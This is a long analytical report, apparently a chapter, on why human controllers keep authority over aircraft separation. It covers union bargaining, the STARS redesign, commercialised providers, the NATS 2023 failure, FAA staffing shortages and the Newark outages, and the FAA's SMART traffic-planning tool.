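NATCA, the controllers' union, can't legally strike or veto new equipment. The federal labour statute lets an agency decide whether to bargain over "the technology, methods, and means of performing work". But the union can insist on bargaining over the procedures for making a change, and over "appropriate arrangements" for employees whom the change would harm.

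If the FAA decided to install software that sends clearances by itself, it could refuse to discuss the purchase with NATCA, the controllers' union. NATCA could still demand talks about training, staffing during the changeover, and what would happen to controllers whose sectors merged. Those talks might take many months, so the union has some power to delay new equipment, but it has very little legal power to stop it.

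The FAA's general contract with NATCA lets the union appoint controllers to agency working groups on new equipment. The two sides also sign separate agreements about particular systems. *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 1997) describes two agreements signed in 1996 for Display System Replacement, a programme to install new screens at the en route centres. One provided for a national union representative and a controller in each region to deal with testing and installation. The other required the FAA to study how the hardware would affect operations and to scientifically evaluate how controllers used it. A working group that included the regional controllers settled disagreements.

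### Federal labour orders since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump removed 40 agencies and parts of agencies from the federal bargaining law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Exclusions from the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes* (2025). The FAA was not on the list, but the order, *Exclusions From Federal Labor-Management Relations Programs* (Federal Register, 2025), lets the Secretary of Transportation exclude it later by publishing a determination. One stated reason is that the department needs a workforce "adaptive to new technologies and innovation".

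The Secretary, Sean Duffy, does not appear to have used this power against controllers. In October 2026 his department and NATCA agreed on a 2.8 percent pay rise tied to new work rules (Vasile, 2026, *DOT, Air Traffic Controllers Reach Deal for 2.8 Percent Pay Raise*). Controllers will have to badge in and out, and the FAA will develop shift guidelines based on workload. The same month, members of Congress sent the FAA a letter asking whether it had met its bargaining duties before introducing a new AI planning tool (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

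NATCA's bargaining rights are intact but less secure than they were. The Department of Homeland Security terminated airport security screeners' union contract in December 2025 despite a court injunction, according to EPI's *Executive Order on “Exclusions from Federal Labor-Management Relations Programs”* (2025). Unions were still contesting the March order in September 2026 (Wagner, *FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts’ court on Trump’s union EOs*, 2026).

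### The dispute over STARS

The best-documented American dispute over equipment concerned the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS), which gives approach controllers new computers and colour displays. The FAA ordered it from Raytheon in September 1996, after abandoning the terminal part of the Advanced Automation System. To save time, it chose a product already built for controllers in other countries and cut the schedule for software development and testing from an estimated 32 months to 25.

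American controllers tried an early version in 1997 and objected to a lot of it:

- Information appeared in opaque windows, which could hide an aircraft behind them.
- Changing the brightness took four keystrokes and a trackball, where the old equipment had a knob that controllers could turn while watching the traffic.
- Widely spaced dots replaced the continuous tail that had shown where each aircraft had been.
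- The keyboard had the layout of an ordinary computer instead of the alphabetical one that controllers knew.

Some of the controllers' objections probably came from habit, since people can learn a new keyboard. But a window that hides an aircraft is a design fault however long the controller practises. The maintenance technicians, who had a separate union, found another fault. The main system signalled problems with colours and flashing images, while its backup used only colours, which could confuse someone dealing with a failure.

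In 1994 MITRE reviewed the failure of the Advanced Automation System and advised the FAA to bring in controller teams at the right time, to avoid alienating controllers and having to make expensive redesigns. But in its February 1995 plan for STARS, the FAA admitted that the schedule "does not provide time for any human factors design development". The agency later planned to evaluate the original design but never did.

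Controllers had some say in STARS. A NATCA member led the group that developed the requirements, and controllers took part in choosing Raytheon. But the requirements were deliberately general so that companies could offer existing products. One required room on the workstation shelf for two pads of paper, which Raytheon's design provided only if the controller pushed the keyboard and trackball to an awkward position. Anyone using the workstation would notice this kind of fault, which is easy to miss in a specification. After the contract was signed, the union's role was only advisory, and it had no formal agreement on STARS until September 1997.

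The only estimate available to the DOT Office of Inspector General for making the windows transparent was $1 million and two months of software work. The wider redesign was far harder because Raytheon had closely combined the software that drew the screen with the software that calculated where the aircraft were. The FAA told the company to separate the two, then introduced the new system in stages. GAO's *National Airspace System* (2002) gives the successive estimates; the last column is the cost per facility.

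| Estimate | FAA facilities | First in service | Last in service | Cost | Cost per facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | 172 | 1998 | 2005 | $0.94 billion | $5.5 million |
| October 1999 | 188 | 2002 | 2008 | $1.40 billion | $7.4 million |
| March 2002 | 74 | 2002 | 2005 | $1.33 billion | $18.0 million |

The 2002 estimate is slightly lower but covers fewer than half as many facilities. The last column overstates the increase somewhat, because the cost of developing the software doesn't fall when fewer facilities get it. The FAA also spent about $90.5 million on interim equipment for facilities that couldn't wait.

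FAA officials told GAO in 2004 that leaving controllers and technicians out of the design phase had contributed to $500 million of extra cost and a three-year delay. They gave the same figures for the effect of the rushed schedule, which had left no time to involve the controllers. Because the two causes overlap, the $500 million can't be attributed to the union, or even entirely to the redesign.

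Other problems had nothing to do with controllers' objections. Raytheon had already missed a software deadline in September 1997 because it hired developers slowly, had more code to write than expected and wrote it more slowly than planned. In 2001 Stefani, an official in the Inspector General's office, told Congress that the deployment schedule was still so aggressive that further overruns were likely. In 2013, when the FAA was installing STARS at 11 large facilities, auditors again saw a significant risk of overruns, mainly because software requirements were unstable, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on Weaknesses With Site-Specific Deployment Requirements and Specialist Training*.

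STARS did not threaten controllers' authority over separation, because they would have issued every clearance themselves on the original version, as they do on the one the FAA eventually installed. The dispute is good evidence that controllers can delay equipment they find unusable, but it doesn't indicate what they would do if a computer took over their decisions.

### Earlier involvement, and a French comparison

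GAO found that involving controllers early helped ASDE-X, the surface surveillance system behind the runway lights. This suggests that controllers' objections were not mainly a way to obstruct new equipment. The FAA consulted controllers and technicians from the first concept onwards, and the first system entered service only five months late. ASDE-X's estimated cost rose from $424 million to $510 million, about 20 percent, compared with 49 percent for STARS between 1996 and 1999. However, GAO also credited managers who understood the technology, and ASDE-X changed much less of a controller's work than STARS did.

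Controllers joined the development of the en route system ERAM late. Much of the work took place while relations between the FAA and NATCA were very bad. The FAA had imposed pay and work rules in 2006 after contract talks failed, and controllers had little formal part in new technology until a new contract was reached in 2009. By then the first centres were finding serious faults in ERAM. The FAA and NATCA set up joint teams in which working controllers tested new versions of the software and helped decide which faults to fix first. In 2011 the FAA added $330 million to the budget and moved completion to 2014. It finished in 2015.

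ERAM went better after controllers joined, but the programme also got more money, more time and better software, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Outright obstruction by controllers is unlikely to explain the early trouble, because the faults were real and controllers later helped put the system into use.

French controllers, unlike American ones, can legally strike, so they have a stronger means of delaying new equipment. France's air navigation service provider, DSNA, ordered an en route system called 4-Flight from Thales in 2011 and first hoped to have it working by about 2015. The Reims centre switched to it in April 2022, the centre near Marseille later that year, and the Paris centre in early 2024.

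Much of the seven-year delay came while engineers were still developing the software, and French controllers have mostly struck over pay, rosters and pensions rather than new equipment. Staffing mattered more at the end, when DSNA had to release controllers for training and restrict traffic while they got used to the new system. Unions negotiate the rosters, so they had some influence over how quickly a centre could make the change. The dates alone don't show how much of the delay came from that influence and how much from technical problems.

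### Jobs, safety and authority

The FAA expected productivity gains from AERA, and a controllers' union has an obvious interest in opposing such gains to protect jobs. The union's concern about safety could also be sincere, since the people most likely to lose work also best understand what the software might get wrong. It is unclear from the union's statements which motive matters more.

NATCA's choices suggest that jobs were not its main concern. Its best-known equipment dispute was about awkward screens, and it has worked with the FAA on metering. A union concerned mainly with jobs would have fought hardest against tools that save labour and cared little about screens. NATCA (2025) welcomed $12.5 billion for modernisation as a "significant downpayment". Its president, Nick Daniels, told members that working with the FAA delivers new programmes faster and more cheaply (Daniels (2025), in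 *Member Update March 28 2025 Message about EO Banning Fed Unions*). That claim serves the union's interests, but the records of STARS and ASDE-X give it some support.

NATCA is much firmer about who separates aircraft. "Humans will separate airplanes," Daniels said in April 2026, according to FLYING Magazine's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026). He was supporting the FAA's AI planning tool, on the grounds that it would organise traffic before the day began and leave separation alone. (By September the union was complaining that it had had no part in the tool's design, testing or introduction, as Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*.)

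IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, takes a similar position. Its policy accepts automation that helps controllers but requires that controllers remain the key element of the system, with enough control to step in when something unusual happens. Speaking for himself, Domogala, a contributing editor for the federation, says that TCAS is far too unreliable to take over separation and that jamming and false signals have made satellite navigation less dependable.

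NATCA has also opposed a proposal to move authority away from controllers. The FAA and NASA were developing Distributed Air/Ground Traffic Management, a concept that would have let pilots choose their own routes and fit themselves into the flow of traffic. According to AVweb's *…Technology Not The Whole Answer*, NATCA's safety director, Doug Fralick, objected that the software couldn't cope with changing conditions at a real airport. He also thought that pilots directing themselves might leave larger gaps between aircraft, and that capacity was short at airports, not en route. If he was right about capacity, giving pilots more freedom in cruise would have brought little benefit even if it were safe. The concept never entered service, but neither did most of NASA's other work on automated separation, so the union's opposition may have made little difference.

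In these American cases, NATCA's refusal never caused the FAA to give up a system that was ready to issue clearances. AERA ended before it reached that stage, and NextGen didn't attempt it. The unions may still have discouraged automation, because managers may avoid proposing something they expect controllers to fight, which would leave auditors with no dispute to study.

The 2025 executive order should have weakened that deterrent, but the FAA has still not proposed letting software separate airliners. Controllers can't strike, but they can resign or retire, so the current shortage gives them bargaining power that an executive order can't remove. The Secretary of Transportation might therefore be reluctant to provoke them.

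## Whether commercialised providers automate faster

The FAA depends on annual funding from Congress to modernise, and some of the trouble with AERA and STARS came from how the agency planned and bought equipment. Many other countries have moved air traffic control into organisations that charge airlines directly and can borrow money. If budgets and politics were the main reason the FAA's automation stayed advisory, these providers should have given software more authority by now.

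### Owners, boards and fees

By March 2005, 38 countries had "commercialised" their air traffic control, according to GAO (2005). A commercialised provider runs as a business and funds itself, whoever owns it, while the government normally still regulates safety. The table also draws on Hampton (2015), in *Foreign Countries’ Processes for Operating Air Transportation Systems*, and Adler, Delhaye and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating air navigation service provider performance*.

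| Provider | Owner and control | Money |
|---|---|---|
| NAV CANADA | Non-profit company without shareholders; airlines, government, unions and private aviation choose 10 of the 15 directors | Fees and bonds |
| NATS (UK) | Government holds 49 percent; an airline group, staff and an airport company hold the rest | Fees under a regulator's price cap, and loans |
| DFS (Germany) | State-owned company; government and employees share the board | Fees and bonds |
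| Skyguide (Switzerland) | Non-profit company, 99 percent state-owned | Fees |
| Airservices Australia | State-owned corporation | Fees reviewed by the competition regulator, and loans |
| FAA | Government agency | Aviation taxes and general revenue, through Congress |

One of AERA's problems was that Congress gave little weight to airlines' savings. NAV CANADA's structure would have eased this problem, because airlines that sit on its board and pay its fees have a reason to support equipment that saves them fuel.

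Relying on fees is also risky. North American flights made up 14 percent of NATS's traffic but brought in 44 percent of its revenue, so the fall in transatlantic flying after September 2001 brought it close to insolvency. The government and the private shareholders had to put in more money.

### The same tools at different dates

The adoption of four tools gives a rough comparison of how quickly providers modernise. One is the remote tower, which lets controllers work from camera images on screens, sometimes far from the airport.

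| Tool | Other providers | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic flight strips | Australia and Canada by 2005 | Nationwide introduction in towers planned for 2026 |
| Conflict probe | NATS at the end of 2011, for London area control | 20 en route centres by December 2006 |
| Data link, en route | Maastricht in the early 2000s; Canada and the UK by 2015 | Basic service at all 20 centres by 2025 |
| Remote tower | DFS at Saarbrücken in 2018; NATS at London City in 2021 | Trial at Leesburg, Virginia, ended in 2023 |

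Controllers keep the authority over separation with all four tools, at the FAA and elsewhere.

The FAA was slow to replace paper flight strips. Shuster (2017), a congressman who wanted to move air traffic control out of the agency, wrote that American towers still used them. According to *Your flight is delayed*, NAV CANADA had switched to screens more than a decade earlier. Maastricht's data link, which Learmount calls the world's first operational system of its kind, at first carried only messages that weren't critical to safety.

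But the FAA had the conflict probe, the tool in the table most closely tied to separation, five years before NATS had its equivalent. NATS's version was also late. It was due in the winter of 2008–9, according to FlightGlobal's *NATS demonstrates support system that can check for potential conflicts*.

Hampton, an official in the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that the providers in Canada, Britain, Germany and France bought technology in small steps and avoided programmes on the scale of NextGen. Three of the four adapted commercial products. NAV CANADA had a capital budget of about $120 million a year and considered $10 million a large purchase, while the FAA had $2.6 billion a year and several projects that would each cost hundreds of millions.

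### What iFACTS does

NATS's conflict probe is called iFACTS (interim Future Area Control Tools Support). According to NATS's *Automation and ATC* (2015), it predicts each flight's path up to 18 minutes ahead using radar, weather data, a model of how aircraft fly and the instructions controllers have entered. It highlights likely conflicts and warns the controller when an aircraft isn't following its expected path.

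Like the American probe, iFACTS allows trial planning. If a pilot asks to climb through the altitude of a crossing aircraft, iFACTS predicts how far apart the two will be, and the controller can test a lower altitude, a turn or a change of speed. The controller still chooses and gives the instruction. iFACTS is near the bottom of the ten-level scale because it mostly evaluates options the controller proposes.

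NATS reported that iFACTS increased airspace capacity by an average of 15 percent in 2012, and by up to 40 percent in some sectors, without extra controllers or new routes. A sector's capacity is the number of flights the provider will let into it, so a sector limited to 40 flights an hour could take 46 with the average gain and 56 with the largest.

These are NATS's figures for its own product. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* estimates an average gain of around 4 percent from similar tools, which would raise the same sector to about 42 flights an hour. The two estimates may assume different starting equipment, so the lower one doesn't disprove NATS's. Either way, the gain comes from helping controllers check their plans faster, so a provider can get it without giving the software any authority.

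iFACTS also spread slowly within NATS. In 2017 only the London area operation used it, according to Aviation Today (2017), and NATS was paying for work on a successor that could serve its other en route airspace too.

### Studies of commercialisation

GAO visited five commercialised providers in 2004 and 2005 and interviewed managers, unions, airlines and regulators. It found that safety had stayed the same or improved. In Canada, for example, losses of separation fell from 0.96 to 0.79 per 100,000 flights in about four years. NAV CANADA's managers estimated that they produced new technology faster than the government had, at half the cost. New Zealand's provider installed a new oceanic system in less than a year.

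But GAO generally couldn't compare performance before and after commercialisation, because the old government agencies had not always collected the same data. It had also chosen the five providers as illustrations and warned against generalising from them.

A larger study, *ATC Commercialization Policy* (McDougall, 2006), compared ten commercialised providers with the FAA from 1997 to 2004 and drew on more than 200 interviews. Serious incidents fell at all ten except Skyguide. The trend in costs per flight was also much better at several providers than at the FAA, with a spread of about 30 percent. Customers and other interested parties consistently said that commercialised providers introduced technology faster than governments did.

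McDougall had no data on the trend in the FAA's safety incidents, so the study can't show that safety improved more at the commercialised providers. The study's funders included NATS, NAV CANADA, DFS and the providers' trade association, and its manager had earlier managed the design of NAV CANADA. These ties make the interviews weaker evidence than the cost figures, though they don't make the findings wrong.

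Adler and colleagues tested the effect of ownership more formally. In their model, a provider's effort to cut costs depends on whose interests it serves:

e* = [P + B(A − P)] ÷ [(P + N)φ]

P, A and N are the weights the provider gives to profit, airlines and national interests, such as those of its staff and local equipment makers. B is the extent to which its charges follow its own costs, and φ is how burdensome its managers and staff find the effort. If the provider can pass on all its costs, B is 1 and the top of the fraction is A. The provider then has no reason to economise unless it cares about airlines, which is an argument for putting airlines on its board.

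The researchers then analysed 37 European providers from 2006 to 2014. They estimated how much traffic a provider could handle with given staff and equipment and what that would cost, separating inefficiency from random variation. Public–private providers were significantly more efficient than state companies or agencies. But the public–private group contained only NATS, Skyguide and the Maastricht centre. Skyguide is almost wholly state-owned, and Maastricht handles only high-altitude traffic.

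By contrast, Dempsey-Brench and Volta (2018), in *A cost-efficiency analysis of European air navigation service providers*, found that ownership had no direct effect on cost efficiency. Both studies measure cost, which is at best indirect evidence about automation.

Robert Poole of the Reason Foundation, a prominent American advocate of commercialisation, argues in *Organization and Innovation in Air Traffic Control* that the US needs organisational reform to make full use of new technology. In the foundation's *Air Traffic Control Newsletter #138*, he cites a GAO list of ideas that had dropped out of the FAA's NextGen plans through 2030, including automated conflict resolution and staffed remote towers for large airports. Remote towers fit his argument fairly well, since British and German providers went ahead with them. Automated conflict resolution fits it poorly, because commercialised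 providers had more freedom to pursue it, yet their controllers still decide how to separate airliners.

### Does size explain the difference?

NATCA objected to GAO's comparison, arguing that controllers in Cleveland alone handled more operations than all of Canada, according to AIN's *GAO, NATCA Spar over Privatized ATC* (2006). McDougall's figures show the Cleveland centre handling 3.0 million instrument flights a year, fewer than Canada's 3.6 million, but NATCA's point about scale still holds because the whole United States had 18.6 million.

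McDougall replied that the principles of good governance don't change with size. That may be true, but installation is harder in a larger system. Hampton counted 317 facilities for the FAA, 49 in Canada and 18 for NATS, so a tool needs far fewer installations to be in wide service in Britain.

Simple productivity ratios can also mislead. Hampton's figures give about 860 instrument flights per controller in the United States and 2,280 in Canada, but they leave out the many private flights that American controllers handle under visual rules. France's provider, a government agency funded mainly by fees, handles about 760 instrument flights per controller.

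The FAA's size explains a slow national rollout much better than it explains withholding authority from software, because the FAA could try automatic clearances in one quiet sector, as a small provider could.

### One flight plan on 28 August 2023

The failure that stopped NATS's flight-planning system began with a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what happened:

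1. EUROCONTROL's computer added extra waypoints to the plan, as usual, and sent it to NATS.
2. NATS's software looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It accepted only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan, which ruled out the two nearest candidates.
3. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
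4. According to the software's calculation, the flight would therefore leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software shut down to keep bad data away from controllers.
5. The backup system received the same plan and did the same. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

Staff could still type in flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so at busy times. The controllers' main system held four hours of processed data, which became less accurate as flights changed speed or route. Staff therefore concentrated on updating the data for flights already in the air, while NATS and EUROCONTROL held others on the ground. They limited UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and had cut the limit to 30 an hour by 13:00.

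Repairs took hours because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue and stopped the system again whenever engineers reconnected it. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS contacted the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

NATS received no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. NATS's penalty for missing its performance targets was about £1.8 million, so its financial incentive to prevent such a failure was weak. Over a longer period, however, delays attributable to the provider have generally been lower in Britain than in Germany, France or Spain.

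Controllers had full authority over separation throughout, but people could not replace the computer that supplied their data. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff to process 80 percent of the normal volume by hand. The failure did not compromise safety because controllers could still work and most of the affected flights had not taken off.

### The ocean and Maastricht

Governance seems to explain some of the difference in pace, at least for flight strips, data link and remote towers. It explains much less well why automation has so little authority, because providers with their own money and boards have left the same decisions to controllers. These providers may share other obstacles with the FAA, such as the difficulty of proving that the software is safe, so their caution doesn't show that controllers will always make these decisions.

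Commercialised providers have other uses for automation. NATS's *Collaborating to increase flexibility of controller validations* (2024) says that some controllers are licensed for only one or two sectors, and that NATS was exploring whether more automation could let them qualify for a wider area.

Oceanic control is a partial exception, but it isn't evidence that commercialised providers automate faster. McDougall found that they had introduced satellite technology over the ocean years before the FAA did. Yet the FAA, a government agency, later gave its oceanic conflict probe unusual authority to determine whether a conflict exists.

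Maastricht is the strongest counterexample, because its ARGOS system is meant to separate aircraft by itself in simple traffic. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* compares two ways to achieve this. A provider could gradually automate more functions in all traffic, but it would then go through a stage in which people monitor the software's decisions. Maastricht chose to fully automate a narrow range of simple situations and then widen it, largely to avoid that stage.

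ARGOS has to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart now, and their predicted positions at least 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead. It also has to identify which situations are simple, and if it gets this wrong, it could handle traffic that it was never meant to handle alone.

Commercial ownership is an unlikely reason for Maastricht's lead. The centre belongs to EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, and serves the national providers of four countries. A better explanation is that it controls only high-altitude traffic and has long experience with data link. Since 2022 its system has also exchanged data automatically with aircraft's onboard computers, according to CANSO's *EUROCONTROL MUAC and Indra launch the world’s most advanced controller-pilot communication system* (2022).

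ARGOS was still in development in mid-2026. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026) invited bids until 22 June for a programmer to work on the controllers' interface.

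## Staff shortages, the Newark outages and the FAA's 2026 AI tool

The FAA has a more pressing reason to automate than Maastricht does, because it is short of controllers. If humans still have authority over separation only because automation has been slow to be adopted, a long shortage of controllers should help to end that delay. So far the FAA has responded by hiring, limiting flights and buying equipment. The AI tool it introduced in September 2026 plans traffic hours or days ahead and doesn't separate aircraft.

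### How short the FAA is

*The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* reports that the FAA had about 11,000 fully certified controllers and another 4,000 in training in April 2026. Measured against the previous year's target of 14,633 certified controllers, the FAA was about 3,600 short. The 2026 plan lowered the target to 12,563, which reduced the shortage to about 1,600.

Most of the reduction comes from a change to the multiplier that allows for leave, training and other time away from traffic. The FAA lowered it from 2.14 to 1.87, which by itself would bring the old target down to about 12,800. Cooper's *FAA slashes hiring target* reports that the agency says modern staffing models and scheduling tools will let it manage with fewer people. NATCA had no part in the plan and disputes the new model, according to FLYING.

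Better scheduling could, in principle, help a lot. Controllers spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift handling traffic, and the FAA wants more than five. At five hours each, 11,000 controllers would spend as many hours on traffic as 13,750 do now. But the average hasn't reached five hours in any year since at least 2008, when it was 4.7. Some of the time the FAA hopes to recover is also useful as slack, such as when a storm arrives or a colleague goes home ill.

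Forty-five years after proposing that computers issue clearances, the FAA has no software for optimising schedules, so managers at each facility draw up the rosters by hand. The plan itself calls this "difficult to understand". The agency has instead relied on overtime, which cost $53 million in 2013 and $259 million in 2025. Many controllers work six-day weeks, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Hiring 2,300 Air Traffic Controllers in Budget Request* (2026).

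### Causes, and the years of training

The FAA employed 6 percent fewer controllers in 2025 than in 2015, while the number of flights rose about 10 percent between 2015 and 2024. GAO traces the decline largely to interruptions in hiring and training. Budget cuts led to a hiring freeze in 2013, and the FAA hired about 1,200 fewer people than planned over three years. A government shutdown stopped hiring and training for 35 days in the winter of 2018–19. In 2020 the pandemic closed the training academy for four months, and many facilities slowed or stopped on-the-job training.

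The FAA prefers to compare current staffing with that of 2000, when traffic peaked. Total controller headcount is 3 percent lower than it was then, while traffic is 16 percent lower. This comparison makes the shortage look milder, but the headcount includes trainees, and a national total doesn't show how unevenly controllers are spread. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that 20 of 26 critical facilities had less than 85 percent of the staff the FAA wanted there.

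New recruits can take two to six years to get from application to full certification. Applicants without experience must pass an aptitude test and medical and security checks. They take a 19-day introduction at the academy in Oklahoma City, then a course of 37 to 66 days. They then learn the airspace at their assigned facility and work live traffic under supervision until they qualify on every position. About 43 percent of the people in GAO's sample who had started at the academy were no longer controllers or trainees by 2024.

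The FAA's forecast therefore shows certified staff growing slowly despite a lot of hiring.

| Fiscal year | New trainees | Total losses, including trainees | Certified controllers at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 2,028 | 1,460 | 10,694 |
| 2026, forecast | 2,200 | 1,711 | 10,968 |
| 2027, forecast | 2,300 | 1,753 | 11,134 |
| 2028, forecast | 2,400 | 1,843 | 11,312 |

The agency hired 2,235 trainees, slightly beating its 2026 target, according to *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* (Ryan, 2026). But if the rest of the forecast is right, it will still be about 1,250 certified controllers short of its reduced target at the end of 2028. The FAA can hire only US citizens, so it can't recruit abroad. Its rivals from Australia to Qatar do recruit foreign controllers, according to *'One of the highest-stress occupations'* (John, 2026).

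### Moving Newark's airspace to Philadelphia

The approach control facility in Westbury, on Long Island, used to handle Newark as well as Kennedy and LaGuardia. It had long struggled to find and train enough controllers, so in July 2024 the FAA moved responsibility for Newark's airspace to Philadelphia. NATCA opposed the move.

The FAA offered controllers incentives that eventually reached $100,000 for some, but only seven volunteered to move. It sent compulsory reassignment notices to 17 others, and 12 controllers moved in the end, according to *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers* (Brodsky, 2026), a report on the inspector general's audit. In the following months, controllers anonymously reported problems receiving communications from New York, according to FLYING's *Duffy Requests Audit of FAA Handling of Newark Airspace*.

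On 28 April 2025 a copper wire burnt out, and for about 90 seconds controllers in Philadelphia could not see the aircraft around Newark on radar or speak to the pilots by radio. It happened again on 9 May, for about as long, when the main communications line and its backup both failed (Lynch, 2025). An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers just over six nautical miles in 90 seconds, which is twice the usual minimum separation near an airport.

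The disruption to passengers lasted much longer. Skores's *Thousands of flights were delayed at Newark Airport* reports that airlines delayed thousands of flights there. News 12's *Newark Liberty Int'l Airport delays prompt federal audit after FAA facility move* reports more than 400 delays and 80 cancellations on one Monday in late July, but doesn't separate the effects of staffing from those of weather or other causes.

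The burnt wire explains the first 90 seconds without radar, but the restrictions lasted for months. The auditors found that the FAA had limited arrivals and departures at Newark because staffing in Philadelphia was persistently low. In June 2025 the FAA had 22 fully certified controllers for the Newark airspace and another 22 in training. By October, six of the 12 controllers who had moved to Philadelphia had retired or left.

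Philadelphia's approach control was reportedly nearly 50 percent below its staffing target. The FAA's workforce plan lists 96 certified controllers in Philadelphia against a target of 110, but that count combines the tower with approach control, so the shortage in the Newark group could be much worse.

The audit found that telecommunications outages at the Philadelphia facility had risen 28 percent since the move, but it did not establish a clear link between the move and the two outages. The project cost nearly $40 million in capital spending, with staff costs on course to exceed $30 million, and both facilities are still short of controllers. In December 2026 the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that he agreed with the findings.

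### What automation would have needed

More automation would not have prevented either Newark outage. Software separating the arrivals would have lost the same radar picture, and it would also have lost contact with the aircraft if it sent clearances over the failed lines. Human controllers couldn't exercise their authority without radar or radio either. During those 90 seconds, pilots relied on the clearances they already had, what they could see out of the window and TCAS to avoid collisions.

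AERA's designers had planned for failures like this by storing backup clearances outside the control centre. A modern system with authority would need a similar backup, communication lines that don't share a weak point, and enough people on duty to handle the traffic after a failure. A facility that had cut its staff because of the software might not have enough people.

### The outage of 21 September 2026

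More than a year after the Newark outages, the Philadelphia facility again lost a main line and its backup. According to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), a circuit failed on 21 September 2026, and when officials tried to switch to the backup, they found that a construction crew in New Jersey had accidentally cut it. The FAA stopped flights at five airports, according to Airways' *FAA Ground Stops Hit Five Northeast Airports After Circuit Failure*, and airlines delayed or cancelled thousands of flights across the Northeast.

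The backup line was already broken when the main circuit failed. A backup line gives much less protection than it appears to if nobody notices a break until they need it. This was a fairly basic maintenance problem, and it stopped traffic on the day the FAA launched its new AI software.

Another technology failure in November caused a nationwide ground stop. CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions* reports that government watchdogs had warned for years about decrepit equipment. *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* (Terpstra, 2026) reports warnings that the FAA was moving too fast and with too little coordination. These warnings are compatible, because keeping old equipment and rushing to replace it can both cause failures.

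### The replacement programme

The government announced the Brand New Air Traffic Control System in May 2025, soon after the first Newark outage. The programme replaces decades-old equipment with a digital network. It swaps copper wires from the 1960s for fibre-optic cable and also covers radios, radars and the computers at control facilities. According to FLYING, GAO had rated about three quarters of the country's air traffic control systems as wholly or partly unsustainable.

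Congress provided $12.5 billion in 2025. *Outdated FAA systems blamed for flight disruptions* (Williams, 2026) reports that officials were seeking $30 billion for modernisation in September 2026. The final cost is uncertain because the FAA had not developed a reliable cost estimate or an integrated schedule, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026). This is worrying because the cost of the agency's Advanced Automation System tripled.

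The new tools include electronic flight strips and wider use of data link, both of which leave decisions to controllers. The FAA expects these tools to reduce workload and errors. They could also remove some of the obstacles to automatic clearances, but the workforce plan doesn't propose automating clearances.

### How a SMART recommendation travels

SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, is the most ambitious new software in the FAA's plans for managing traffic. The agency began limited use on 21 September 2026 with flights at Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and at Baltimore/Washington. On 10 November it announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centres. (GAO counts 21, probably because it classifies one of the combined facilities differently.)

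Suppose storms are likely to push 50 flights an hour tomorrow evening into a sector that can take 40. Based on the accounts in Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, the process would go roughly like this:

1. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and identifies the likely overload.
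2. FAA specialists in Washington review the data and recommend a change, such as sending ten of the flights another way.
3. They send the recommendation to the FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes it to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace.
4. Managers at those facilities decide whether to act on it.
5. Controllers separate the flights as usual, whichever route the flights take.

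SMART is thus at about level 4 on the ten-level scale, or lower if it only points out the overload. Its recommendation is less binding than a metering time, which controllers must normally meet. People also have hours to examine the recommendation, so their right to refuse it is a more realistic check than a veto they must use within seconds.

A bad recommendation could still make a controller's job harder. If SMART overestimated a sector's capacity, its advice might contribute to more traffic there than the controller could comfortably handle. The controller would still have full authority over separation but might have no good option except to ask for fewer aircraft.

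SMART may restrict airlines more than controllers. Bedford told a Senate hearing that the FAA needed to manage traffic itself "rather than rely on commercial airlines to simply schedule however they want". The tool analyzes all airlines' planned flights together and suggests small changes to reduce congestion. Each airline plans around its own costs and has little reason to move a flight to help a competitor.

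### The early results

By the FAA's count, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutings by early November. Pope reports that the new routes were on average 10 minutes quicker and used just under 80 gallons less fuel. That adds up to about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons saved over 50 days, with fewer than four flights rerouted a day. The tool is part of a 12-year, $875 million contract with Air Space Intelligence, which had already built planning software for Alaska Airlines and other carriers. The contract averages about $73 million a year, so SMART will have to produce much larger benefits to justify its cost.

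It may do so as its use spreads, but the published figures are too limited to predict that. They don't include how many recommendations managers declined, or whether experienced traffic managers would have found the same routes without SMART. The FAA also hasn't explained what it compared the rerouted flights with. If it used the flight time in the original plan, some of the predicted delay might never have happened.

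An average for rerouted flights also excludes the flights that weren't rerouted. Moving one aircraft out of a busy sector can shorten its flight but delay another aircraft on the new route. A better test would compare total delay on similar days with and without SMART, including the flights that SMART didn't move. It would also measure controllers' workload, since the FAA promises to reduce their stress, which fuel savings don't measure.

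### Reactions to the rollout

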